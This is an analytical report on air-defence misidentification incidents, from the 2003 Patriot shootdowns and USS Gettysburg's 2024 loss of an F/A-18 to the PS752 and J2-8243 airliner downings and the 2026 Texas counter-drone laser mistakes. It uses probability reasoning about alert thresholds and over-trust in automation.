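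The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF and got no answer. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired. The board found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement.

The board criticised the criteria, which were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its base happened to fit them. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter", based on the known threat from Iraq.

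Broad criteria make sense for a system that may have to fight anywhere. But once the Army knew its batteries would face Iraq, including missile types that Iraq did not own could only endanger friendly aircraft. Removing those types would have barely weakened the defense, whereas raising a threshold usually lets some real threats through. The main risk was that intelligence about Iraq's weapons might be incomplete, which would justify some margin around the known threat, but hardly one wide enough to include every such missile in the world.

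The missing IFF reply involved problems with both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. IFF replies could use Mode 4, which is encrypted, or Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, and the failure might not have been visible in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The battery could query Mode 4 but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board concluded that this omission made the accident more likely, but the codes would have mattered only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1, and a power failure may have disabled both modes.

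Silence in response to an identification query was weak evidence that a target was a missile. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Suppose that one friendly aircraft in a hundred fails to answer and that enemy missiles never answer. If 4,000 friendly aircraft fly for every missile, there are 40 silent friendly aircraft for each missile, even though a missile is 100 times as likely to be silent as a friendly aircraft.

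The crew had little other information. Their battery was operating autonomously, and its communications suite was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board believed that with that picture they would have been more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

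The RAF board found that the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different things, but the board's is probably more reliable because it had witness statements from both countries. Even a short delay mattered, because the board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats, and neglected the specific threats from Iraq and the recognition of false alarms.

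A crew would understandably not wait, because a real missile would have come closer with every second they spent watching it. But a crew that had practised with false alarms would at least have known that a track's label can change, and might have used some of that minute to see whether this one did.

People outside the battery also contributed to the shootdown. ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, but the planners who set them had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were or how far their missiles could reach. There was a procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but aircrew could follow it only if they knew about the failure.

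### The F/A-18 and the third incident

Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, after classifying it as a ballistic missile. The pilot died. Much less is public about this loss, because the Army's inquiry reports and the Defense Science Board's full report remain secret. According to the board's public summary, investigators often had too little data to establish exact causes. The error is in some ways stranger than the one that killed the Tornado's crew, since a ballistic missile falls from far above where fighters fly.

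An American pilot also attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. The board blamed much of this on a general lack of shared information. Commanders tended to assume that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft were exchanging data and working from a shared identification of each track. But the links and software needed for this did not exist, and a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone".

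### Two errors in 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties (individual aircraft flights) during the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. That is about 4,600 sorties per missile, though the Defense Science Board put the ratio at 4,000 to 1. By Hawley's count, US Patriot units made 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft.

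| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening missiles that Patriot engaged | 9 ÷ 9 | 100% |
| Friendly aircraft shot down, per sortie | 2 ÷ 41,000 | 0.005% |
| Engagements that were against real threats (precision) | 9 ÷ 11 | 82% |
| Engagements that were against friendly aircraft | 2 ÷ 11 | 18% |

Patriot engaged every missile and one in 20,500 friendly sorties, so it was 20,500 times as likely to engage a given missile as a given friendly sortie. But friendly sorties outnumbered missiles by about 4,556 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an engaged target was a missile were therefore 20,500 divided by 4,556, or 4.5 to 1, which is nine correct engagements for every two mistaken ones.

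Patriot's error rate of 0.005% was far lower than that of the detector in the earlier worked example, which at its attack setting would have flagged more than 2,700 of the 41,000 sorties. But for 99% of Patriot's engagements to be correct, its error rate would have had to be about 22 times lower still, or one error in about 450,000 sorties.

The sortie is a rough unit because many aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. With about 60 Patriot fire units deployed, the board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a tiny chance of error in each could lead to a loss. The 18% figure is also very uncertain because it comes from only 11 engagements, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%.

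The 18% figure also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine, and nothing else had changed, the two friendly aircraft would have made up about 2% of the engagements. Patriot would have looked much more reliable, although the same three people would have died. The percentage helps a crew decide how far to trust the next alarm, but judging the harm to friendly aircrews requires counting the losses.

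Patriot's success against the nine missiles counts strongly in its favor. The Defense Science Board rated eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as Iraq's Scuds had in 1991, but fear of chemical warheads meant that crews had to hit them at high altitude and defend large areas. One chemical warhead on a crowded base might have killed far more people than the three aircrew Patriot killed. If the only alternative had been no Patriot at all, a commander would have been right to keep it as it was.

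But the Army had other choices. All nine missiles were ballistic, whereas Patriot shot down the Tornado because the aircraft met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Tightening those criteria would not have let any of the nine through. The F/A-18 is a harder case because the computer classified it as a ballistic missile, the type Patriot was there to stop. Changing the criteria for ballistic missiles might have weakened the defence, but there is too little public information to tell by how much.

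### Known errors that never reached the crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how Patriot units had reached the point where such losses were almost inevitable. He was worried about what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and colleagues read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

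Hawley traces the losses to "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate tasks, and users adopt the result, without properly considering how this affects people's performance. The operators are left with whatever the computer cannot handle. Patriot's designers and testers paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train operators for them.

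One such task was catching the computer's mistakes. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers never fully corrected this in later software, and the crews' training, tactics and standing procedures did not reflect it. Everyone assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 made the problem seem less urgent, and users still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

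This is probably the least excusable part of the story. The Army could not have foreseen every fault in a Tornado's IFF, but its own tests had revealed the misclassifications. A crew that did not know about them had every reason to treat the symbol on the screen as fact rather than as strong evidence that could be wrong.

The Army also made matters worse by training crews largely through rote drills and tending to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Hawley nevertheless warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had trained them to do.

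Hawley is equally critical of his own profession. The Army's human-factors specialists had assessed Patriot since the 1980s, but they concentrated on controls and displays and relied heavily on questionnaires, even as the operators' job changed. When tests revealed problems with human performance, officials often blamed training and promised to fix the problems later, but mostly did not. The specialists' journals had discussed the Vincennes disaster widely, but Hawley found no mention of it in the Patriot assessments.

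His explanation is persuasive about the Army as an institution, but greater vigilance would have been of limited help on the night ZG710 was lost. A sceptical crew would still have had no IFF reply and no view of the wider airspace. They could only have waited, which they had been trained to regard as a mistake. To exercise judgement, they needed independent information about the track as well as permission to doubt the computer.

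### What changed after 2003

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's main actions, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing Mode 4, improving how air-defence systems share information, and providing safe corridors for returning aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that a controller check every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure.

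The Army wrote new Patriot software to deal with many of the faults and tested it in 2006. It also tried moving firing decisions from two people in a van to a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. Hawley's team took part in the evaluation and found that crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the lost or mismatched tracks that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test.

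Despite these results, the Army mostly ignored the problems with training and human performance when it asked to release the software. Hawley describes great pressure to approve the release and fix these problems afterwards. The reasons were partly bureaucratic. Programme managers had to submit a plan for correcting any equipment fault, and an independent evaluator followed their progress, but he judged that he had no authority to demand the same from the commands responsible for training.

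By 2007, the air-defence school had begun to replace crew drills with exercises that required active thinking, and the Army was revising how it tested new versions. But the 2006 test had shown that new software alone had not removed the conditions that led to the 2003 losses.

### USS Gettysburg under real attack

Missiles were a regular danger in the Red Sea in December 2024, whereas they had been extremely rare in the sky over Iraq. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which carried the same Aegis system as Vincennes, was in charge of air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman.

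On 21 December the carrier launched its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew of Gettysburg expected. According to AP, the other ships in the group spent several hours defending themselves. They shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

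At about 23:25 UTC, in the early hours of 22 December local time, F/A-18s were returning to the carrier. Gettysburg's crew took them for cruise missiles and fired at two of them about a minute apart. The first jet's two aviators, who had been refuelling other aircraft, saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The pilot of the second jet accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind. The ship also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

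Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times, drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that the battle watch captain did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes. A faster order might not have saved the first jet, and the captain would have had only seconds to prevent the second launch, but nobody could have known at the time that there would not be a third.

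The Navy released the investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. Investigators found that several sources of information had failed or become unreliable:

- Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, had gone down from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 that evening and had been performing poorly for weeks.
- The ship's IFF equipment had several intermittent faults, including out-of-date information on the display. The people on watch did not know that it was not working.
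- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the crew fired.
- The radar on the surveillance aircraft overhead was also having problems.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times report that the ship's crew had lost track of which aircraft were still flying and believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared on their system as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

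Poor coordination helped cause Gettysburg's mistake. The ship had rejoined the group only days earlier and had spent just seven of the previous 45 days with it. Its officers did not help plan the strike, and the air wing's defence briefing did not reach every unit. When the Houthis fired back early, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors to object.

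Investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it, a central finding quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to stop the mistake. They also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group, and the cruiser crew's failure to challenge the decision forcefully.

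### Why a real threat did not justify the shot

Gettysburg's crew were right to expect attacks, so their case differs from the Patriot losses, which could suggest that the main danger is an operator who expects attacks that hardly ever come. Nobody has published how many friendly aircraft were flying that night, but if there were 40, they outnumbered the four threats that the group shot down by only 10 to 1. A cruise missile that hits a ship can also kill many more people than a jet carries. If letting a missile through is 100 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the decision rule permits firing even on evidence that is several times more likely to come from a friend.

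On those assumptions, a low threshold was defensible. Yet the Navy could reasonably condemn the decision, because a working system would have supplied overwhelming evidence that the aircraft were friendly. They were Navy jets on their way to land on the carrier, and a valid IFF reply, a position on Link 16 or a current list of aircraft still in the air could have identified them. Such evidence is hundreds or thousands of times more likely from a friendly jet than from a cruise missile, so it would outweigh even a strong expectation of attack. Faulty equipment deprived the crew of some of this evidence, and they failed to use the rest.

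The false belief that every jet had landed was especially dangerous because a crew that thinks no friendly aircraft are flying will conclude that anything unidentified is hostile, however carefully it sets the threshold for firing. On Vincennes, the crew's expectations made an attack seem more likely than it was. Gettysburg's crew may have judged the number of missiles quite accurately but were wrong about how many friendly aircraft were still in the air. The early Houthi attack contributed to this error as well as to the fear, because it led commanders to change what the jets were doing. A real attack can therefore make harmless traffic harder to recognise when mistakes are most likely.

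The crew of Tornado ZG710 did not know that their IFF had failed, and the people on watch in Gettysburg did not know that theirs was unreliable. In both cases the fault produced the same result as an enemy that does not answer. A crew can discount missing replies only if the equipment warns them that it has stopped working, or if someone checks it and tells them the result.

Outsiders can't easily test the verdict on the captain because the Navy blacked out so much of the report. The investigators themselves wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group. That seems fair. The captain made the final mistake, but his superiors had left his ship in charge of the group's air defence even though its identification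 equipment was failing and it had had very little recent practice with the carrier. Hodges left the post about a month later, and the Navy has declined to describe any penalties.

Navy officials later said the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. They reported spending more than $55 million to correct faults in Aegis and starting 15 training initiatives. The fixes came after more than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting.

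Similar losses have continued in the war with Iran. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot was thought to have fired. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still cited no final finding on the cause. On 4 December 2026, after a series of Iranian drone and missile launches, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz when another US aircraft fired on the jet by mistake, according to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026).

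## Airliners hit during missile and drone alerts: Flights PS752 and J2-8243

The Patriot and Gettysburg crews fired at their own side's military aircraft, but air defence crews expecting an attack have also hit scheduled airliners. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight J2-8243 was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, during a drone attack when two explosions crippled it. It crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In both cases, civil flights continued while missile crews near the airport were ready to fire.

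### Tehran on 8 January 2020

On 3 January, an American drone strike near Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals. Iran retaliated at about 02:00 Tehran time on 8 January (22:30 UTC on 7 January) by firing about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its commanders expected the United States to strike back and had placed mobile missile launchers around the capital. The fullest public account of what followed is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which a team of officials compiled partly from classified intelligence.

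One launcher, a Russian-made Tor-M1 with a range of 12 to 16 kilometres, had arrived west of Tehran at around midnight. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, later said that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire". The air defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times, he said, but the United States launched none that night.

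Tehran's international airport stayed open, and eight airliners took off between the Iranian missile attack and the departure of PS752. From about 04:00 the military had to approve each departure, so that its crews could tell civil aircraft from hostile ones. The pilots of PS752 asked to start their engines at 05:51 and had permission by 05:55. The Tor crew fired at the aircraft less than 20 minutes later.

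### The misaligned launcher and the lost message

Iran's accident investigators published their final report in March 2021. They attributed the shootdown to an air defence unit that mistook the airliner for a hostile target, according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*. The first error they described was in the launcher's heading. A Tor crew has to align the system with north, and this system was off by 105 degrees (an Iranian report of July 2020 gave 107 degrees, according to DW). PS752 was climbing out of an airport to the southeast, but on the operator's screen it would have seemed to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

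The operator began assessing the aircraft at 06:13:56 and classified it as a threat. By the Iranian account, he tried to report it at 06:14:19 to a coordination centre whose approval he needed to fire, but the message never got through. He fired 20 seconds later without an answer, and launched a second missile 30 seconds after the first. The aircraft hit the ground at 06:18:23.

Hajizadeh said the operator had ten seconds to decide, but in the Iranian timeline, 43 seconds passed between the first assessment and the launch. Either way, the operator had very little time and was under real pressure, since a subsonic cruise missile can cover 12 kilometres in about 50 seconds.

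Iranian rules prohibited the operator from launching without approval, but when nobody answered, he took the silence as leaving the decision to him. Iranian officers suggested that the communications network might have been overloaded, even though no enemy missile came that night, and the Canadian team thought an overload was consistent with its own assessment. Communications links are most likely to fail during an alert, when every unit is reporting at once, which is a reason to decide in advance what an operator should do when nobody answers.

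The misalignment does not fully explain the misidentification, because it would not have changed the aircraft's apparent speed or climb. An airliner climbing after take-off should look very different from an incoming cruise missile, although the Canadian team did not know how precisely this launcher displayed altitude. The team also could not establish whether the launcher had a working IFF set. Russian sets may use a different radio band from civil transponders, in which case PS752's working transponder could not have replied. The crew of Vincennes had faced a similar gap in identifying Iran Air Flight 655.

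### Canada's objections

The Government of Canada's team accepted much of the Iranian account. It found no evidence that anyone had planned or ordered the shootdown, and nothing to contradict the claim that the operator fired without permission. It mainly objected that the Iranian investigators had treated the military's conduct as outside their remit, and so said almost nothing about the operator's training, his supervision, or how he had tried to identify the aircraft. The team could not confirm that he had called the coordination centre.

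The most important factual dispute concerns the earlier flights. Canada argues that if the launcher had been misaligned with its radar on all night, nine previous departures should have appeared on its screen in the wrong place. The operator's commanders would then have had several chances to notice that his reports did not match their own picture of the airspace. Iran says the error arose when the crew moved the launcher 100 metres at 04:54, and that they then kept it on standby until 06:07. If true, this would largely answer Canada's argument, because the previous airliner had left at 05:39 and PS752 would have been the first departure that the misaligned radar could have detected.

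The Canadian team found it hard to believe that a crew on the highest alert had left its radar off for over an hour. It also doubted that such a short move would upset the alignment. These doubts are reasonable but are inferences. The launcher's recordings might settle the question, but Iran has not given the Canadians access to them.

Canada was not a neutral investigator, since fifty-five of its citizens had died and it was preparing to seek reparations. Outsiders also cannot check the classified part of its evidence. Rudaw's *Canada says Iran reckless in downing Ukrainian flight* reports that Iran rejected the findings. However, the criticism of the decision to keep the airport open depends little on classified evidence, because most of the relevant facts come from Iran's own report.

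### The cases against Iran

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom sued Iran at the International Court of Justice in July 2023 (*Joint Application Instituting Proceedings*, 2023). The Court has not yet considered whether Iran broke the law. In January 2025 Iran objected to the Court's jurisdiction and to the admissibility of the claim, according to the Court's *Aerial Incident of 8 January 2020* (2025). The four states answered those objections in May 2025.

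They have also brought a complaint before the Council of the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Iran objected that the four states had not met a requirement to negotiate first, and that the United Kingdom had not proved that any of its nationals were on board. The Council rejected these objections on 17 March 2025, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice (2025). The four states filed their reply on 27 March 2026 (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran*, 2026), so this case too is still about jurisdiction.

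In its appeal, Iran calls the shootdown inadvertent and says its forces were on heightened alert because they expected an American attack, according to Babel's *Iran appeals court decision to consider case on merits*. The alert helps explain the operator's mistake, but it does not excuse the people who kept the airport open, because they knew about it and the airlines had no official warning.

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. Iran therefore investigated a shootdown by its own forces. According to PS752 Justice, the website of the victims' families, ICAO has since amended the annex to deal with conflicts of interest, effective 23 November 2028.

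### The drone alert at Grozny

Flight J2-8243, an Embraer 190 from Baku, was about to land at Grozny when the cockpit voice recorder recorded an impact at 05:13:31 UTC. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain read out a warning that a rear service door was open. Eight seconds after the impact, the cabin began to lose pressure. Orda's *AZAL Plane Crash* gives these details from Kazakhstan's preliminary report. A second impact followed almost at once. The crew flew the damaged aircraft across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near the Kazakh city of Aktau.

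The preliminary report, published in February 2025, attributed the damage to "external objects". Kazakhstan's Transport Ministry said damage to several parts of the aircraft was consistent with a missile strike, but stressed that its findings were not yet conclusive, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025).

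On 28 December 2024 President Vladimir Putin of Russia apologised to President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan for the fact that the "tragic incident" had happened in Russian airspace. He said air defences had been repelling Ukrainian drones around Grozny at the time, but did not say they had hit the airliner. In Dushanbe on 9 October 2025 he told Aliyev that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the airliner. He also mentioned a Ukrainian drone in the sky and technical faults in the Russian air defence system.

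Russia and Azerbaijan settled their dispute over Flight J2-8243 in April 2026. Their *Joint Statement* (2026), published by Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace and announces an agreement on compensation. According to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences*, Russia has closed its criminal case, and Azerbaijan has dropped its demand that Russia punish those responsible.

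"Unintended operation" could mean that a crew fired at the wrong aircraft, that a missile went astray, or that equipment malfunctioned. Azerbaijani media have published audio and a letter said to show that an officer received an order to fire, but no investigator has publicly confirmed that they are genuine. Somebody probably mistook J2-8243 for a drone, but this has not been established.

Kazakhstan's final report might clear this up, but it had not appeared by November 2026. *Kazakhstan Releases Interim Findings on Azerbaijan Airlines Crash* (The Times of Central Asia, 2025) describes the interim findings that the Transport Ministry published on the first anniversary of the crash. Earlier that month, the ministry was still waiting for two foreign laboratories to finish their examinations (Novruz, 2025, *Kazakhstan awaits foreign lab results before releasing final AZAL crash report*). After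 the April settlement, the ministry told reporters that it would continue its investigation and publish the result, according to Caucasian Knot.

### How an alert changes the odds

An alert can make an operator expect thousands of times as many hostile tracks, but the number of civil tracks stays the same unless someone stops the flights.

Nine airliners, including PS752, left Tehran between Iran's missile attack and the shootdown. The other figures in this paragraph are invented. Suppose an operator expects an average of 0.0001 enemy missiles on an ordinary night. During the alert, he thinks there is a one in ten chance of a raid that would send ten missiles through his sector, so he expects an average of one. He also believes that a track from the direction of Iraq is 20 times as likely to be produced by a missile as by an airliner.

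| Situation | Missiles expected | Airliners expected | Odds before seeing the direction | Chance that a track from Iraq is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 0.0001 | 9 | 1 to 90,000 | 0.02% |
| Alert, airport open | 1 | 9 | 1 to 9 | 69% |
| Alert, airport closed, one chance in ten that an airliner remains | 1 | 0.1 | 10 to 1 | 99.5% |

If shooting down an airliner is as bad as letting a missile through, the operator should fire when the chance that a track is hostile exceeds 50%. He would ignore the track on an ordinary night and fire during the alert. But if his launcher is misaligned like the one near Tehran, firing will be a mistake, because all airliners climbing out of the airport appear to come from Iraq. The track's direction is then not evidence of an attack, and the chance that it is hostile is no more than the 10% he started with.

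Closing the airport would have kept airliners out of the crew's range, though the compass heading would still have been wrong and the link to command still broken. If a crew with both problems wrongly fires at one airliner in 50, the chance of losing at least one of nine flights is 17%. If closure leaves a one-in-ten chance that a single airliner is still in range, the risk drops to 0.2%. The crew can still fire at real missiles as before. Raising the threshold for firing would also have protected the airliners, but it would have let some missiles through.

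This protection works even when no one knows what will go wrong. If a technical fault caused the explosions near J2-8243, a stricter threshold might not have helped, but turning back to Baku would have kept the aircraft safe.

The table's last row carries a danger, because a crew told that the sky is empty will be more ready to fire at any airliner that remains, as Gettysburg's crew were when they believed all friendly jets had landed. Even if a crew were certain to shoot down any remaining airliner, the overall risk in this example would be 10%, still below the 17% with the airport open. Controllers still need to account for every aircraft in the air before anyone tells the missile crews that the sky is clear.

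### What closing the airspace would have cost

Before PS752 took off, 21 flights had landed at the Tehran airport that morning and nine had left. If a closure had delayed all 30 by six hours, with 170 people on each, the delays would have totaled about 30,600 hours, or three and a half years. If each of the 176 victims lost 40 years of life, they lost about 7,000 years in total. Even if an hour of delay were as bad as an hour of life lost, closing the airport would have been worthwhile once the chance of such a shootdown exceeded about 1 in 2,000. The airlines' costs would raise that threshold, but hardly enough to change the conclusion on a night when Iran expected American missiles. At Grozny, the immediate effect of turning J2-8243 away would have been a disrupted journey for 67 people.

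Iran's military had rated the risk to flights leaving Tehran as "low", and stood by this rating after the shootdown. The Government of Canada's team replied that events had proved the rating wrong, although a small risk can be assessed correctly and still end in disaster. Iran's own conduct is a stronger reason to doubt the rating. Its military rated the risk of misidentification as "high" on four air routes near the Iraqi border, and controllers emptied those routes from about 05:15. Iran explained that aircraft so close to the border could not get clear in time if the Americans attacked. PS752 was about as exposed, because it had been in the air for less than three minutes when the missile crew fired.

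A government can have serious reasons to leave its airspace open. Closing it before a surprise attack would warn the enemy, though this reason no longer applied once Iran's missiles had landed. An alert can also last for weeks, and Hajizadeh said that the danger of war had been exceptional for more than a week. A closure costs more each day it lasts, and an enemy who knows that a few cheap drones will shut an airport can keep sending them. These are good arguments against closing an airport for as long as tension lasts, but much weaker ones against closing it for the hours when a counterstrike seems most likely, or while drones are known to be nearby.

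Closing an airport for an attack that never comes only delays passengers, so a government can close its airspace on fairly weak evidence of an attack and still require strong evidence before its air defense crews fire.

### Who could have closed it

The operator near Tehran could decide whether to fire but had no power to stop the flights. The Canadian team thought it very likely that Iran's Supreme Council for National Security made the final decisions on airspace during the crisis. The military was approving each departure, so it could also have simply refused them all until the alert had passed. It cleared PS752 within minutes, and Iran has never shown whether anyone told the missile crew that the flight was coming.

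At Grozny, the Russian authorities had to decide whether to close the airspace. Russia has an emergency procedure for this, the Carpet plan, in which controllers clear the airspace around an airport. Aliyev complained in January 2025 that the authorities had announced it only after the airliner was hit. If he is right, they had a way to protect the flight but used it too late.

Civil regulators can also act, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did when it closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, in 2026. Airlines can refuse to fly, but they rarely know where the missile launchers are. Iran's investigators suggested that Ukraine International should have followed events on social media, although they conceded that no other airline leaving Tehran that day had restricted its flights. The FAA barred American airlines from Tehran's airspace at 03:40, two and a half hours before PS752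 took off, and specifically mentioned the danger of misidentification, but Ukraine was not on its distribution list.

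## Counter-drone lasers on the Texas border, 2026

In February 2026, US personnel twice fired a military laser at harmless objects near the Texas border with Mexico. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers near El Paso fired at what they thought was a drug cartel's drone and reportedly hit a party balloon. About two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock destroyed a drone belonging to CBP, the agency they were there to support. Nobody was hurt, so these mistakes did far less harm than those that brought down airliners over Tehran and the Strait of Hormuz. But the government has since bought more of these lasers and begun to install them elsewhere in the country.

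### Why the Army wanted a laser

AeroVironment, an American arms manufacturer, builds the LOCUST laser. Aerospace News gives its power as 20 kilowatts. LOCUST tracks a small drone and holds a beam on one part of it until the heat disables the drone. Rain and moist air weaken the beam.

The laser's main attraction is its low price per shot. AeroVironment's chief executive puts it at about $3, compared with $4 million for a Patriot missile, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside a 'first of its kind' counter-drone laser test* (2026). An army that fires such missiles at cheap drones can run out of missiles, or money, before the enemy runs out of drones. A Pentagon official quoted in *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* (Lopez, 2026) also stressed that lasers have "deep magazines" and can be used against swarms. Drones are a real danger in wartime; an Iranian drone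 killed six American service members at the start of the 2026 war.

A low cost per shot has a drawback in airspace that civilians use. A crew with a few $4 million missiles has a reason to check a doubtful target, even if it doesn't care about the target's owner. A crew firing a laser at $3 a shot doesn't have that reason, although the owner loses just as much if the shot is a mistake.

### The balloon near El Paso

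*Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the military had kept a LOCUST laser at the border since at least July 2025. In January 2026 the Pentagon lent one to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose staff the military had trained to use it. Officials from the Pentagon and the FAA, the civil aviation regulator, planned to meet on 20 February to discuss the risk to civil flights, but CBP used the laser near the Army's Fort Bliss in the week of 9 February.

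Late on 10 February the FAA ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace up to 18,000 feet around El Paso's airport, which handles about 100 flights a day. Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues note in *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser* that the closure would have expired the day after the planned meeting. The FAA lifted it after about eight hours, during which medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, 45 miles away.

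Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the FAA and the Pentagon had acted against "a cartel drone incursion". But officials speaking anonymously soon told reporters that the FAA had closed the airspace because of the laser. *El Paso flights resume after anti-drone laser testing* (Crellin, 2026) reported that Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said she had no information about drones at the border. Duffy's explanation was also odd because drones cross this border constantly and the FAA does not normally close a city's airspace when they do.

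Accounts of what the laser hit still conflict:

- NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) reports that the target now appeared to have been a party balloon.
- A source told Muntean and colleagues that there were four balloons.
- Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) states that the firing "did not hit a target".
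- The aviation magazine FLYING mentions a balloon but adds that CBP reportedly disabled at least one cartel drone as well.

The balloon account is the best supported, since several news organisations heard it from their own sources, but no agency has publicly confirmed it. The report of a disabled cartel drone is doubtful because the Army described its shooting down of three drones in August as the laser's first use to defeat cartel-linked drones along the southern border.

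### The CBP drone at Fort Hancock

CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* dates the shootdown at Fort Hancock, a small border town about 50 miles from El Paso, to Wednesday 25 February, although some other reports give Thursday, when the news came out. The Pentagon, the FAA and CBP said in a joint statement that the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, far from populated areas and commercial aircraft. They did not say whose drone it was. The FAA then closed a small area of airspace around the town until late June, without affecting commercial flights.

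According to a preliminary internal report, CBP had not told the military it was flying there, so the soldiers treated the drone as unknown. FLYING's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure* attributes this to an unnamed Pentagon official quoted in the New York Times. Like the crew of USS Gettysburg, the soldiers did not know a friendly aircraft was in the air. A shared flight schedule could have prevented the loss without making the soldiers slower to fire at a real cartel drone.

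### What the April safety agreement covered

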